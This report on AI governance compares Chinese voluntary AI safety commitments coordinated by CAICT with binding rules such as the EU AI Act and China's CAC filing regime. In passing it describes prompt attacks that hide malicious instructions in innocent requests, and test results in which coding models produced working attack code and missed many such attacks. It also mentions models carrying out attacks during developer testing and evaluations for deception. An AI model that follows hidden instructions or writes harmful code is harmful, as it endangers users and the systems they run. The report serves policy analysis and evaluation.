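# Voluntary AI safety commitments coordinated by state-affiliated technical bodies, compared with binding regulation

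## What state-affiliated technical bodies do, and how this differs from regulation

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers about how they will test, secure and monitor their systems. In several countries, a research, testing or standards body close to the government drafts these promises, gathers signatures and later asks the companies what they have done. Such a body cannot punish a company that does nothing. Binding regulation has many of the same aims, but a public authority can enforce its rules.

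In early 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, asked the companies behind a set of AI Safety Commitments to explain by 15 March how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, describes the purpose as compiling best practices for the industry and notes that the commitments lack binding enforcement. A company that missed the deadline therefore risked losing little more than some goodwill.

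In late August 2026 the European Commission asked developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, such a request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline and warn of the fines for a misleading answer, and the company "shall supply" the information. *Article 101* of the same text makes failing to answer an infringement in its own right and caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% cap therefore applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

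### The terms

A state-affiliated technical body is a research, testing or standards organisation that a government owns, houses or directs, such as CAICT. In its technical role, it can advise and convene but cannot punish. However, it often works for a ministry that can, and a company answering its questions will know that. AI safety institutes, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes as government-backed institutions with a focus on AI risks, are a newer type. Japan AISI's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists evaluation guides, international standards and conformity assessment (checking that a product or organisation meets a standard) among that institute's activities.

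State-affiliated technical bodies practice soft coordination, which means steering companies through commitments, information requests, published comparisons and guidance, without a legal duty to comply. Their basic tool is the voluntary commitment, a public promise that creates no new legal duty for the company that signs it (the signatory). Existing law may still apply. For example, a company that advertises a safety test it never ran could be liable for misleading its customers, even if the promise to run the test was not legally binding.

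Binding regulation consists of rules that a public authority can enforce with fines, orders or refusal of market access. *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010) defines conventional regulation similarly, as state control of economic actors through mandatory legal rules, with monitoring and coercive enforcement. CAICT's request looks like a mild form of such monitoring, without the mandatory rules or coercive enforcement.

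Co-regulation sits between the two. A law sets the duty and a voluntary code offers one accepted way to meet it. The European Union works like this: a developer of a general-purpose model can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or comply with its three chapters another way, as the lawyer Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, explains. So the signature is optional and the duty is not. Signing has some legal weight all the same, since the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. (Some scholars use "co-regulation" more loosely, for any rule-making that public and private actors do together.)

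Three technical terms appear in nearly every set of commitments. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Red-teaming means testing a model by trying to make it fail or behave harmfully. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk leads it to act, and how it then acts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are the best-known examples, and CAICT referred to both when it encouraged Chinese signatories to share how they evaluate risk.

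### The working cycle

In a full cycle of soft coordination, a state-affiliated technical body drafts commitments, recruits signatories, asks for implementation details, compiles and publishes companies' practices, and revises the commitments. As a last step, the guidance sometimes becomes a standard or a law. Nothing obliges the body to continue after companies sign. At every step it needs something from the companies, and because it cannot compel them, it must offer something in return.

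To draft a text that companies will sign, the body has to know what they already do and what more they would accept. It can offer them a say in the wording, which is valuable because the wording determines much of what the commitments require. The Chinese signatories pledged, among other things, to allocate resources to dedicated safety teams, and almost any team would satisfy that. According to Concordia AI, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, put more emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds. A written threshold is much more useful because an outsider can see whether a company has published one and, given the test results, whether a model has crossed it.

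A body coordinating voluntary commitments needs to recruit enough large developers that staying out begins to look odd. It can offer them favourable publicity and a place in a group that officials pay attention to. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the Chinese signatories. But voluntary commitments cover only the developers willing to sign. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, observed that the leading Western developers signed the Seoul commitments, while most Chinese companies did not.

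Implementation details are what a signatory reports about how it keeps a commitment, including its safety team, tests, risk thresholds and incident procedures. Requesting them is delicate because some are commercially sensitive and some may be embarrassing, so the body has good reason to offer discretion. CAICT already does this when it runs safety tests on Chinese models. In the last quarter of 2024 it tested nine multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) and seven language models. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* (2025), an issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI, notes that CAICT does not publicly attribute scores to specific companies. Anonymity probably brings in developers that would refuse a public ranking, but it also prevents customers from finding out which models did badly, so market pressure cannot take the place of fines.

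The body turns the answers into best-practice guidance, which is non-binding advice compiled from what companies report or from tests of their systems. To do this, it needs answers detailed enough to compare and the companies' consent to publish them. Firms whose practices are included get some credit, and smaller developers get a template they would otherwise have to work out alone. Those who produce such guidance, at least, seem to see demand for it. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), a report on AI safety governance published in January 2026, argues that industry urgently needs a systematic framework for action. Guidance based on self-reporting is biased because companies choose what to send in. Readers learn what the better-prepared companies claim to do, but very little about what is usual.

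Technical bodies can revise voluntary commitments quickly. CAICT led the first version of the Chinese commitments in December 2024 and a second in July 2025. AI Frontiers found the second version slightly expanded, with marginally more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. A technical body has a reason to keep its revisions modest, because companies can refuse new terms and signatories can leave if it asks for too much. It can offer them a text that keeps up with the technology and contains no surprises.

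Some guidance later becomes formal standards or rules. In January 2025 TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued a draft map of 24 current and future AI safety standards. By March a committee under the industry ministry had drafted its own plans, which aimed to finish the standards in two to three years (Concordia AI describes both). In Europe, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the measures in the code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already adopted voluntarily. Such comparisons give rule-writers the evidence they need at this stage that a practice works in a real company. Early adopters may get a rule that resembles what they already do.

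### Why companies answer

Reputation is the most visible motive. Abbott and Snidal, writing about labour conditions, human rights and the environment, found that a growing number of large firms had adopted self-regulation because of public demand, concern for their reputation and the hope of changes that would also raise profits. The signatories of the Chinese commitments explicitly seek a good reputation abroad, calling self-discipline "a critical foundation for gaining the trust of the international community" in the English text carried by the Chinese site Secrss.

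However, firms can gain a good reputation with little effort. Abbott and Snidal cite a United Nations survey of the world's 500 largest companies in which virtually all respondents reported having human rights policies or management practices. A body that asks only whether a policy exists should therefore expect firms to say yes. Abbott and Snidal also describe firms that tried to avoid mandatory rules by adopting largely symbolic codes of conduct, some of which critics later exposed as shams.

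Companies also gain a less visible benefit, which is access to officials. A company that answers CAICT is talking to the industry ministry's own think tank, and can explain its difficulties before anyone writes a rule about them. This access gives the company influence, because officials who need a workable standard tend to start from practices they have already seen described. A company can want access and influence without caring about safety, and large developers have an advantage in gaining both because they can spare staff for the correspondence.

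Fear of enforcement can also lead companies to cooperate voluntarily. In July 2026, days before the EU's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had carried out attacks during testing. Commission officials said both companies had told them before the disclosures, and one official added that they would see "if we need to follow up more formally". Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which draws on Reuters, calls these briefings voluntary, but the approaching enforcement powers gave the companies a reason to provide them.

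### Orchestration and the shadow of hierarchy

Two ideas from political science help explain how a body without powers gets things done. The first is orchestration, in which a public body pursues its aims through willing intermediaries. Abbott and Snidal developed it in a 2009 article in the *Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law*, when companies and campaign groups were writing voluntary standards for global business faster than governments could agree on treaties. They contrasted an "Old Governance" of central authority, bureaucratic expertise and hard law with a "New Governance" of dispersed authority, dispersed expertise and soft law. In the new model, the state picks out the better private schemes, supports them and pushes them to improve. Abbott and Snidal thought that states were doing far too little of this at the international level, which they called the "orchestration deficit".

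They distinguished directive orchestration, which uses the state's authority (for instance, by making a benefit conditional on joining a scheme), from facilitative orchestration, which relies on help such as funding, information or endorsement. CAICT's dealings with companies look mostly facilitative. It works through the AI Industry Alliance, the Chinese industry body that launched the 2024 commitments. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) names this collaboration as one reason why CAICT has updated its safety tests more regularly than the organisations behind two other Chinese benchmarks. Orchestration appeals to governments because companies hold most of the expertise on frontier models, and working through them lets a government use it. But an industry alliance consists largely of the firms that the government wants to steer, so an orchestrator that presses too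 hard can lose its intermediary.

The shadow of hierarchy is the idea that self-regulation works because a law could follow. "Hierarchy" means the government's power to command, and the "shadow" is the prospect that it will use that power. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) studied voluntary agreements by industry in European environmental policy and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves.

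Suppose a law would cost a company €100 million, and joining a voluntary scheme lowers the chance of that law from 50% to 30%. The scheme is then worth up to €20 million to the company, which is the fall in probability multiplied by the cost of the law. If nobody expects a law, or if the law is certain to come whatever companies do, the scheme is worth nothing as a way to avoid it. When a law is certain, a firm might still join to shape the details or practise compliance.

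At least one case counts against the argument that a credible threat of legislation makes self-regulation work. In a discussion paper for the London School of Economics, Niclas Meyer examined self-regulation in Europe's intermodal transport industry, which moves freight by a combination of road, rail and water. The industry regarded the European Commission's threat to legislate as very credible, and public authorities had a comparatively high degree of control over the private process. Under these conditions, the theory predicts that the threat should work, but it did not have the predicted effect. One industry cannot refute the general pattern, but this case shows that a credible threat is not sufficient.

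The threat of AI legislation is stronger in some places than in others. In March 2025 the standing committee of China's legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI, and Concordia AI judged a comprehensive AI law to be distant, although narrower binding rules already applied to the same companies. Both ideas help more to explain why companies join a scheme than to show whether they then behave differently. Whether they do has to be measured, and the best evidence comes from older programmes in the chemical industry.

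### Five questions for comparing arrangements

The labels "voluntary" and "binding" conceal a good deal of variety, and five questions bring it out.

1. Who is covered? A voluntary scheme reaches the companies that sign. A law reaches everyone who meets its definition, including the developer that would never have signed, though a narrow definition can leave out a great many firms.

2. What do companies disclose, and to whom? A report that goes only to a technical body may be franker than a published one, but it is of no use to customers, researchers or rival firms until the body releases something. An official who can demand documents may learn more, or may receive answers that lawyers have gone over line by line.

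3. Who verifies it? Verification is a check by someone other than the company that a reported practice exists and works. Reading a company's account of its red-teaming does not count, and neither does publishing it. Testing the model does, at least for claims about how the model behaves. Under the AI Act the Commission can fine a company that refuses it access to a model for an evaluation.

4. What follows when a company falls short? The answer may be a fine, an order, removal from a list, bad press or nothing at all. A penalty on paper also needs an authority with the staff and the will to impose it.

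5. How fast can the terms change? The Chinese commitments had a second version after about seven months, while the industry ministry's standards committee allowed itself two to three years for new standards. Speed helps when the technology moves quickly. It also helps a company that wants to drop a promise, because a commitment that needs no legislature to strengthen it needs none to weaken it either.

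## China: how CAICT collects and publishes company safety practices

CAICT advises the government, helps set technical standards, tests AI models and publishes long reports on AI governance. It also provides the secretariat of the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), the industry body behind the AI Safety Commitments. The two are so closely linked that AI Frontiers describes the alliance as part of CAICT. Yu Xiaohui is president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA, so the same person leads the institute that asks companies about their safety work and the secretariat of their industry association.

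Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator with which companies must file public AI services before launch, as the country's lead AI regulator. CAICT's parent is instead the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees industrial development. A company therefore probably has less to fear from sending a thin answer to CAICT than to the CAC.

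Still, the alliance's pledges have influenced law before. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, writes that AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 and wrote a self-discipline pledge for the industry. He traces China's later rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to that work. If he is right, companies can gain the influence they hope for by cooperating with CAICT, although one precedent is thin evidence.

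### The six commitments

CAICT drafted the AI Safety Commitments through the alliance, and 17 companies endorsed them on 24 December 2024. The English text in AGORA contains six commitments.

1. To appoint a leader and a specialised team for AI safety, define "realistic" risk baselines, take appropriate safety measures for open-source releases, and manage risk from development through to deployment.

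2. To have red-teaming experts test models before each release or update. For large models, the priorities are understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.

3. To protect training data against poisoning (someone planting corrupt material in it), and to encrypt operational data and restrict access to it.

4. To secure the software and hardware on which their systems run, with regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and an incident procedure that assigns responsibility.

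5. To disclose their safety measures and tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and risks.

6. To research frontier safety, including the risks of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and embodied AI such as robots, and to share the findings.

The signatories include most of the best-known Chinese developers. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent signed, as did the start-ups DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.AI, and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud arm. Other signatories include Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, the security company 360, and China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary. Moonshot AI is not among them, although Singer places its reasoning model alongside DeepSeek's as a competitor to OpenAI's o1.

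The second commitment is the most demanding because it sets a deadline that outsiders can see. When Alibaba releases a model, for example, its red-teamers should already have finished their work, although the company does not have to publish what they did or found. The first commitment is much looser because each company sets its own risk baseline. The baseline only has to be realistic, which a company could take to mean whatever it already does.

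None of the six commitments specifies what a company must do when a model fails its tests. A developer could red-team a model, find that it readily writes malware, release it anyway and still have kept the second commitment. The text also has no deadline, complaints procedure or way to remove a signatory. The companies declare themselves "subject to the oversight of all stakeholders", but the text gives stakeholders no way to exercise that oversight.

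The lack of a stated consequence is also the main way the Chinese commitments differ from the Seoul commitments. Singer found that the two texts use similar and sometimes identical language on red-teaming, transparency and internal organisation. The Chinese text says more about data and infrastructure security, and specifically addresses open-source releases, where Chinese developers are especially competitive. The Seoul text centres on red lines for severe risks and the steps a company will take if a model crosses one. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted to show it was embracing AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. This is plausible but can't fully explain the difference, because within three months CAICT was pointing the signatories to two Western frameworks built around such thresholds.

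### The request and the disclosure website

CAICT set a deadline of 15 March 2025, less than twelve weeks after the signing. Concordia AI took the active follow-up as a sign that CAICT was serious about having the commitments implemented.

The request covers safety teams, evaluation datasets and, optionally, methods for evaluating risk, and some answers would reveal much more than others. Any large company can produce a chart of its safety team, but the chart won't show whether the team has ever delayed a product. An evaluation dataset is much more informative, since it shows what the company counts as unsafe and, if published, lets others repeat the test. Companies have a good reason to withhold such datasets, because a rival (or the company itself) could train a model to pass the published questions. The risk evaluation method matters most for severe harms, and should show which results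 would worry the company and how it would respond.

The answers appeared in July 2025, when CAICT and the alliance opened a disclosure website around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on the conference reports that the site listed five new signatories, bringing the total to 22: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of the five is a leading developer of frontier models, so the scheme grew mostly among companies that build AI into other products or protect systems from attack.

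According to CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, 18 of the 22 signatories disclosed how they carried out the commitments, and four disclosed nothing. At least one of the 18 must have been a new signatory, because only 17 companies had signed before. The 82% response rate is good for a voluntary exercise, but the report names neither group, so customers cannot learn from it which companies disclosed nothing. It also mentions no consequence for those four.

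The website published 43 practices under the six commitments. If all 18 companies had described one practice for each commitment, there would have been 108, so CAICT must have merged similar answers or left some out, or companies must have skipped some questions. Concordia AI describes the entries as brief summaries of common practices, which suggests merging. That is a sensible way to write guidance, but it makes it hard to hold companies to account, because a reader learns that red-teaming before release is common but cannot tell whether a particular developer does it.

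CAICT's report sorts the material into safety team structures, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods, emergency response "and so on". The list does not include evaluation datasets, one of the two things CAICT had asked for by name. Because the list is open-ended, companies may still have submitted some, but CAICT would have had good reason to mention them if it had received many.

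Concordia AI judged the disclosures "relatively generic" and found that they gave no detailed insight into individual companies' practices. Concordia AI is not neutral here, because at the same conference it published a much more demanding risk framework, written with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab. But CAICT's own report, published half a year later, mostly supports this judgment of the disclosures.

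### A second version under a new sponsor

The conference also produced a revised text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. Eight institutions launched it in Paris in February 2025: Tsinghua and Peking universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, three laboratories, and two think tanks under MIIT, one of which is CAICT.

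*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the institute's main function was to represent China in international discussions. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Because it is a network, the government also did not have to choose one institution as the national champion. An official of China's main planning agency confirmed at the conference that the founders had government support, but as of October 2025 the institute had no dedicated staff and no budget of its own, according to AI Frontiers. Its sponsorship therefore gave the commitments more standing abroad but added no capacity to check whether companies kept them.

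The English preamble mentions the trust of the international community, while the Chinese one mentions only the trust of society, a small difference that fits this outward role.

The first five commitments stayed essentially the same, but the sixth changed. Signatories to the old version promised to research frontier risks, and the new version adds a promise to prevent them, in particular the misuse of AI in high-risk scenarios. It doesn't define which frontier risks it covers, or whether misuse includes chemical weapons, fraud or something else. The new text also no longer names agents or embodied AI, and it drops a phrase about "uncontrollable elements" in frontier applications, which was the original's closest reference to the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

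Under the seventh commitment, which is new, companies would take part in international dialogue on AI safety and share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. They would also support public education and skills training to help narrow the global divide in access to AI. Of these activities, only sharing experience has much to do with whether a model is safe.

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published a more specific framework at the same event. It sets red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and several other dangers, and a companion report tests 18 advanced models against them. Shanghai AI Lab belongs to CnAISDA and helped to launch the revised commitments, so the network could have used these thresholds, but the commitments contain none.

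#### Did DeepSeek stay out?

AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. If DeepSeek had signed in December 2024 and refused in July 2025, that would seriously damage the scheme, since DeepSeek was the Chinese developer that foreign governments watched most closely. The opposing view is that the July text was a plan for further work, which no company had yet had the chance to sign.

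The documents support the second view. In the framework, CnAISDA's members make the pledge, and the founding members are all universities, laboratories and think tanks. CnAISDA's announcement names Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and the other MIIT think tank as having launched the text with CAICT. It lists no company signatories, so Alibaba and Tencent are missing as well as DeepSeek. CAICT's January 2026 report also attributes the 22 signatures to the December 2024 commitments and none to the July framework.

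The confusion is understandable because Concordia AI listed the five new signatories among the changes in the updated version. But Concordia described them as joining the original 17, which included DeepSeek, so there is no good evidence that DeepSeek withdrew. AGORA's English list calls the company "Beijing DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name. It is less clear whether DeepSeek was among the 18 companies that disclosed their practices. Knowing that would tell us more about its attitude than the absence of its signature from the updated version, which no company seems to have signed.

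This also means that, as far as the published record shows, six months after the promises to prevent misuse and to share experience abroad were released, no company had committed to either.

### From answers to guidance

CAICT's January 2026 report is the main guidance published after the disclosures. Its framework covers management and technology at three stages: developing a model, deploying it in a system, and using it in an application. The report recommends that companies start with a specialised team, regular internal audits and written rules approved by senior managers. It also recommends that they assess risks when a project begins and whenever the system changes significantly.

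The technical advice is more concrete. For example, CAICT recommends three layers of guardrails for a running system, and describes them in enough detail that an engineer at a small company could build something from the description. The first filters sensitive words, using a list that the operator keeps up to date. The second tries to recognise harmful intent in requests that contain no forbidden word. The third limits what an agent may do, for instance by pausing it or asking the user to confirm before it takes an important action.

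For testing before release, CAICT advises red-teamers to plan attacks from an attacker's point of view and to look for weaknesses that appear only over several turns of conversation or when a model combines text with images. It also recommends checking models for hallucination (confident false output) and for deception, including tests that disguise a dangerous task as a routine one. The report does not suggest how many attacks to try or what failure rate should stop a release, so two companies could follow the advice and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

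The company examples are uneven. Some are fairly specific:

- Tencent's Zhuque Lab built a tool, AI Infra Guard, that scans 30 kinds of AI software component for known weaknesses.
- iFlytek audits the code of its training platform, its model interfaces and its web administration pages, looking for flaws such as database injection and unauthorised access.
- China Mobile issued internal guidelines that sort AI risks into those of infrastructure, of providing services and of using them.

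CAICT does not say whether these examples came from the disclosure exercise. But all three companies are signatories, and the first two examples correspond closely to the fourth commitment, on infrastructure. They describe specifically what the company looks for but omit how often it looks, what it has found and how quickly it repairs faults.

Safety teams were the first subject of CAICT's request, but the report describes them in more detail at American companies than at Chinese ones. It covers the committees and offices that Microsoft has created since 2016, and the mix of privacy, legal and security specialists in IBM's responsible technology office. Its only sentence on Tencent and Alibaba says that they have also set up AI safety governance bodies. If the signatories had sent CAICT detailed accounts of their teams, this would have been the natural place to include them.

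The same thing happens with risk thresholds. For ordinary compliance, CAICT cites Alibaba, which checks its products for problems with personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, CAICT advises companies to define how much risk they will accept, but its example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and it cites no Chinese company. CAICT had pointed signatories to that framework in early 2025 and was still presenting it as the model to follow in January 2026. The simplest explanation is that CAICT received little on the subject worth publishing, though some signatories may have thresholds that they prefer not to publish.

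It is also hard to tell how much, if at all, the disclosures shaped the guidance. CAICT had already published a report on AI risk governance in December 2024, the same month as the commitments, with a framework for companies covering overall governance and how to identify, assess and respond to risks. In the preface to the later report, CAICT presents it as building on that work and on other CAICT publications going back to 2021. The later report describes the 43 practices as an achievement of industry self-discipline but does not explain how CAICT drew on them. Four signatories (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and China Mobile) are among the twelve organisations that CAICT thanks for guidance, support and help. They may have influenced the text more through direct conversation than through what they published on the website.

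CAICT advises companies to complete a safety assessment and filing before they launch a generative AI service, and to label AI-generated content, but Chinese rules require both. Including required practices gives companies a single list to follow, but it makes the effect of the voluntary commitments harder to measure, because a company may report as voluntary something the rules required.

CAICT does seem to have learned something about how companies work, and its most useful passages describe problems. It observes that large companies usually assign AI safety to one business department, although managing it requires cooperation from the IT, research, legal and compliance departments. As CAICT puts it, a small department can hardly move a big corporate group. This is a frank comment on the first commitment, which a company can satisfy by setting up such a department. CAICT also reports that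 developers struggle to turn abstract principles into practical requirements, and that companies building on someone else's model have little control over faults inside it.

The guidance may lead to firmer requirements. CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems, which will set requirements for a company's organisation, procedures and risk controls. The standard was still in development in January 2026. Once it exists, auditors will be able to check a company against a fixed list of requirements, which they cannot do with 43 summaries of common practice. How much this helps will depend on the wording, because a standard that only requires companies to have procedures would lead auditors to check documents rather than what companies do.

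### What CAICT's tests can confirm

CAICT also tests models, which gives it information that doesn't depend on what companies choose to report. With the alliance and more than 30 other organisations, it runs the AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests that attack a model and record how it responds. The benchmark has over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods, such as hiding a malicious instruction inside an innocent-looking request. It covers more than 30 types of risk in three groups: forbidden content, data security and social ethics. In 2025 CAICT reorganised the benchmark under five headings, including frontier risk.

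In November 2025, CAICT published an assessment of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, three companies that had signed the commitments. CAICT used real open-source code to build more than 15,000 test items in nine programming languages. According to Concordia AI, CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

The detailed results were worse than the ratings suggest. Testers without expertise who described the program they wanted in words obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks. When asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted only 53.7% of the time.

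The results don't show whether these companies broke their promises, even if every one of the models came out after December 2024. The companies had promised to red-team their models, and a company that red-teams a model and then releases it with weak defences has done what it promised. Without a published threshold, CAICT can report that a model is risky, but it can't compare its figures with a limit the company set for itself.

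Still, this is much better evidence than the disclosures. Anyone can download an open-source model, so CAICT could run the tests without the developer's consent. The figures also describe how the models behave, which is what most people care about. Accountability is the weak point, because Concordia AI's account lists the number of models in each risk grade but doesn't identify who made the two worst.

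Model tests also don't cover a large part of the commitments. They can't show whether a safety team has any authority, whether a company encrypts its users' data or whether its incident procedure works outside working hours. Someone would have to read internal documents, interview staff or watch an exercise to check these, and the commitments give CAICT no right to do so.

In a November 2025 report, CAICT noted that foreign evaluations tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese ones concentrate on whether models comply with domestic law, policy and values. It also ranked governance measures by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control over very advanced AI a medium-to-low priority because it considered this very severe but unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI was surprised to find nothing about chemical,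 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, since Yu had publicly warned in July of AI misuse in those fields. With these priorities, CAICT will probably learn a good deal about forbidden content and insecure code, but less about the most extreme risks.

CAICT does not claim to have verified the disclosures. In July 2025 it promised to put the revised framework into practice through further disclosure, testing and verification. In January 2026 it still described such testing as a future step. It wrote that the industry could advance practical testing through its commitments, controlled trials and cooperation with third parties, and that this would help ensure that what companies disclose is true and effective. This implies that nobody has yet confirmed the disclosures. CAICT also acknowledged that the industry has no agreed test methods, which makes results from different institutions hard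 to compare.

### No visible second round in 2026

If CAICT collected disclosures annually, a second set would have been due around July 2026, giving the first chance to see whether companies had improved. There is no public record of a second round, new signatories or a test of the 43 practices. ChinAI reported that CAICT launched a 2026 edition of its safety evaluations, but those test models and do not check companies' disclosures.

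The World AI Conference of July 2026, which President Xi Jinping opened, would have been the obvious occasion to report what companies had done since signing the AI Safety Commitments. The chair's fifteen-point statement, which CCTV News published in full as *2026世界人工智能大会主席声明* (2026), does not mention the commitments, though one point urges the world's leading AI companies to develop the technology prudently, fit their models with the necessary guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. MIIT, CAICT's parent ministry, used the conference to present an international action plan on AI ethics. *China unveils international AI ethics governance action plan at Shanghai conference* (Zhang, 2026) describes the plan as a call to other countries, with aims that include ethics education and the protection of vulnerable groups. Its summary does not mention what Chinese companies had done since signing.

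Concordia AI covered the first disclosure round closely, but no headline in its *AI Safety in China* from May to October 2026 announces a second. Headlines leave out small developments, so CAICT may still have added companies or practices to its website. The headlines do show that individual companies kept changing their safety arrangements. One from October 2026 mentions a new safety department at ByteDance, whose cloud arm was among the first signatories. In a second round, ByteDance could usefully explain how large that department is, whom it reports to and whether it can stop a release.

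## China: the binding rules the same companies face

A company must complete a filing procedure with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) before it can lawfully open a chatbot to the public, whereas a company that ignored CAICT's questions in 2025 could keep running its chatbot. The filing requirement comes from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which date from July 2023 and took effect that August.

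In 2023, Chinese developers held back chatbots for months while the CAC finalized the Measures, then released several major products once the rules were in force, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Because the rules applied to all of them, no company lost ground to a law-abiding domestic rival by waiting. A voluntary scheme can't offer that protection because developers that don't sign can launch whenever they like.

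### How a filing works

Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* (2025) compares the procedure to a licensing regime and describes it with the help of a Chinese consultancy and other analysts. In outline:

1. The developer establishes that it has to file. Anyone who offers the public a chatbot or an image generator must do so.

2. It carries out a safety assessment, which includes testing the model against a bank of questions. The questions cover risks listed by TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee.

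3. It gives the regulators access to the model before launch, so that they can check its performance themselves.

4. The provincial cyberspace authority and the national one decide. Both must approve before the developer can register the service.

The biggest difference from CAICT's disclosure exercise is that the CAC can make access to a model a condition of entering the market. CAICT gets access to a closed model only if the developer agrees.

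Developers had registered 64 services by the end of 2023 and added 238 in 2024, for a total of 302. The total counts services, not companies, so it isn't directly comparable with the 22 signatories of the AI Safety Commitments, but the filing duty clearly applies much more widely. Moonshot AI, for example, did not sign the commitments but still has to file its public chatbot.

The filing duty also has gaps. The national standard that supports the procedure defines a generative AI service as one that provides content to the public, so a model that a company uses only internally falls outside the definition, however capable it is. Publishing a model's weights (the parameters that make it work) for others to download also seems to fall outside it, although a company that builds a public chatbot on those weights would have to file. This second gap matters because Chinese developers increasingly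 release their models this way. Experts cited by Reuters worry that people can modify and redistribute such models with little oversight.

### What the national standard tests

TC260 published a technical document on generative AI safety in February 2024 and then developed it into a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). The standard sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect on 1 November 2025.

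The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including inciting subversion, pornography and harmful falsehoods. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property, and seven concern individual rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable content, matter for services with higher safety needs, such as medical information.

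The main numerical requirements are these:

| What the company must check | Figure |
|---|---|
| Source of training data | Reject it if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Training data after filtering | At least 96% acceptable in a manual sample of 4,000 items or more, and at least 98% in an automated check of a tenth of the data |
| Keyword library for filtering | At least 10,000 entries, with weekly updates |
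| Test questions on generated content | At least 2,000, covering all 31 risks, with monthly updates |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 |
| The model's answers | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |

The 5% and 90% limits are in the main text, while the other figures come from an appendix of reference methods.

A model can therefore pass even if one in ten of its sampled answers contains a listed risk. The limit applies to the model's output before any further processing, and the filters that the company adds to the finished service should catch some of the risky answers.

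The two sets of refusal questions balance each other. If a cautious developer trained its model to refuse anything that touches on Chinese politics, the model would do very well on the questions it should refuse but badly on the others, which must cover China's political system, beliefs, history and heroes, among other subjects. The main text directs companies to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer everything else.

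Companies have some discretion because they can write the questions themselves. The appendix sets a minimum of 50 questions on each of the 17 risks to do with core values and discrimination, and 20 on each of the other 14. That makes 1,130 questions, so a company with the minimum of 2,000 can choose the subjects of the remaining 870, and could pick ones that its model handles well. Regulators have their own access to the model, which guards against this if they ask different questions.

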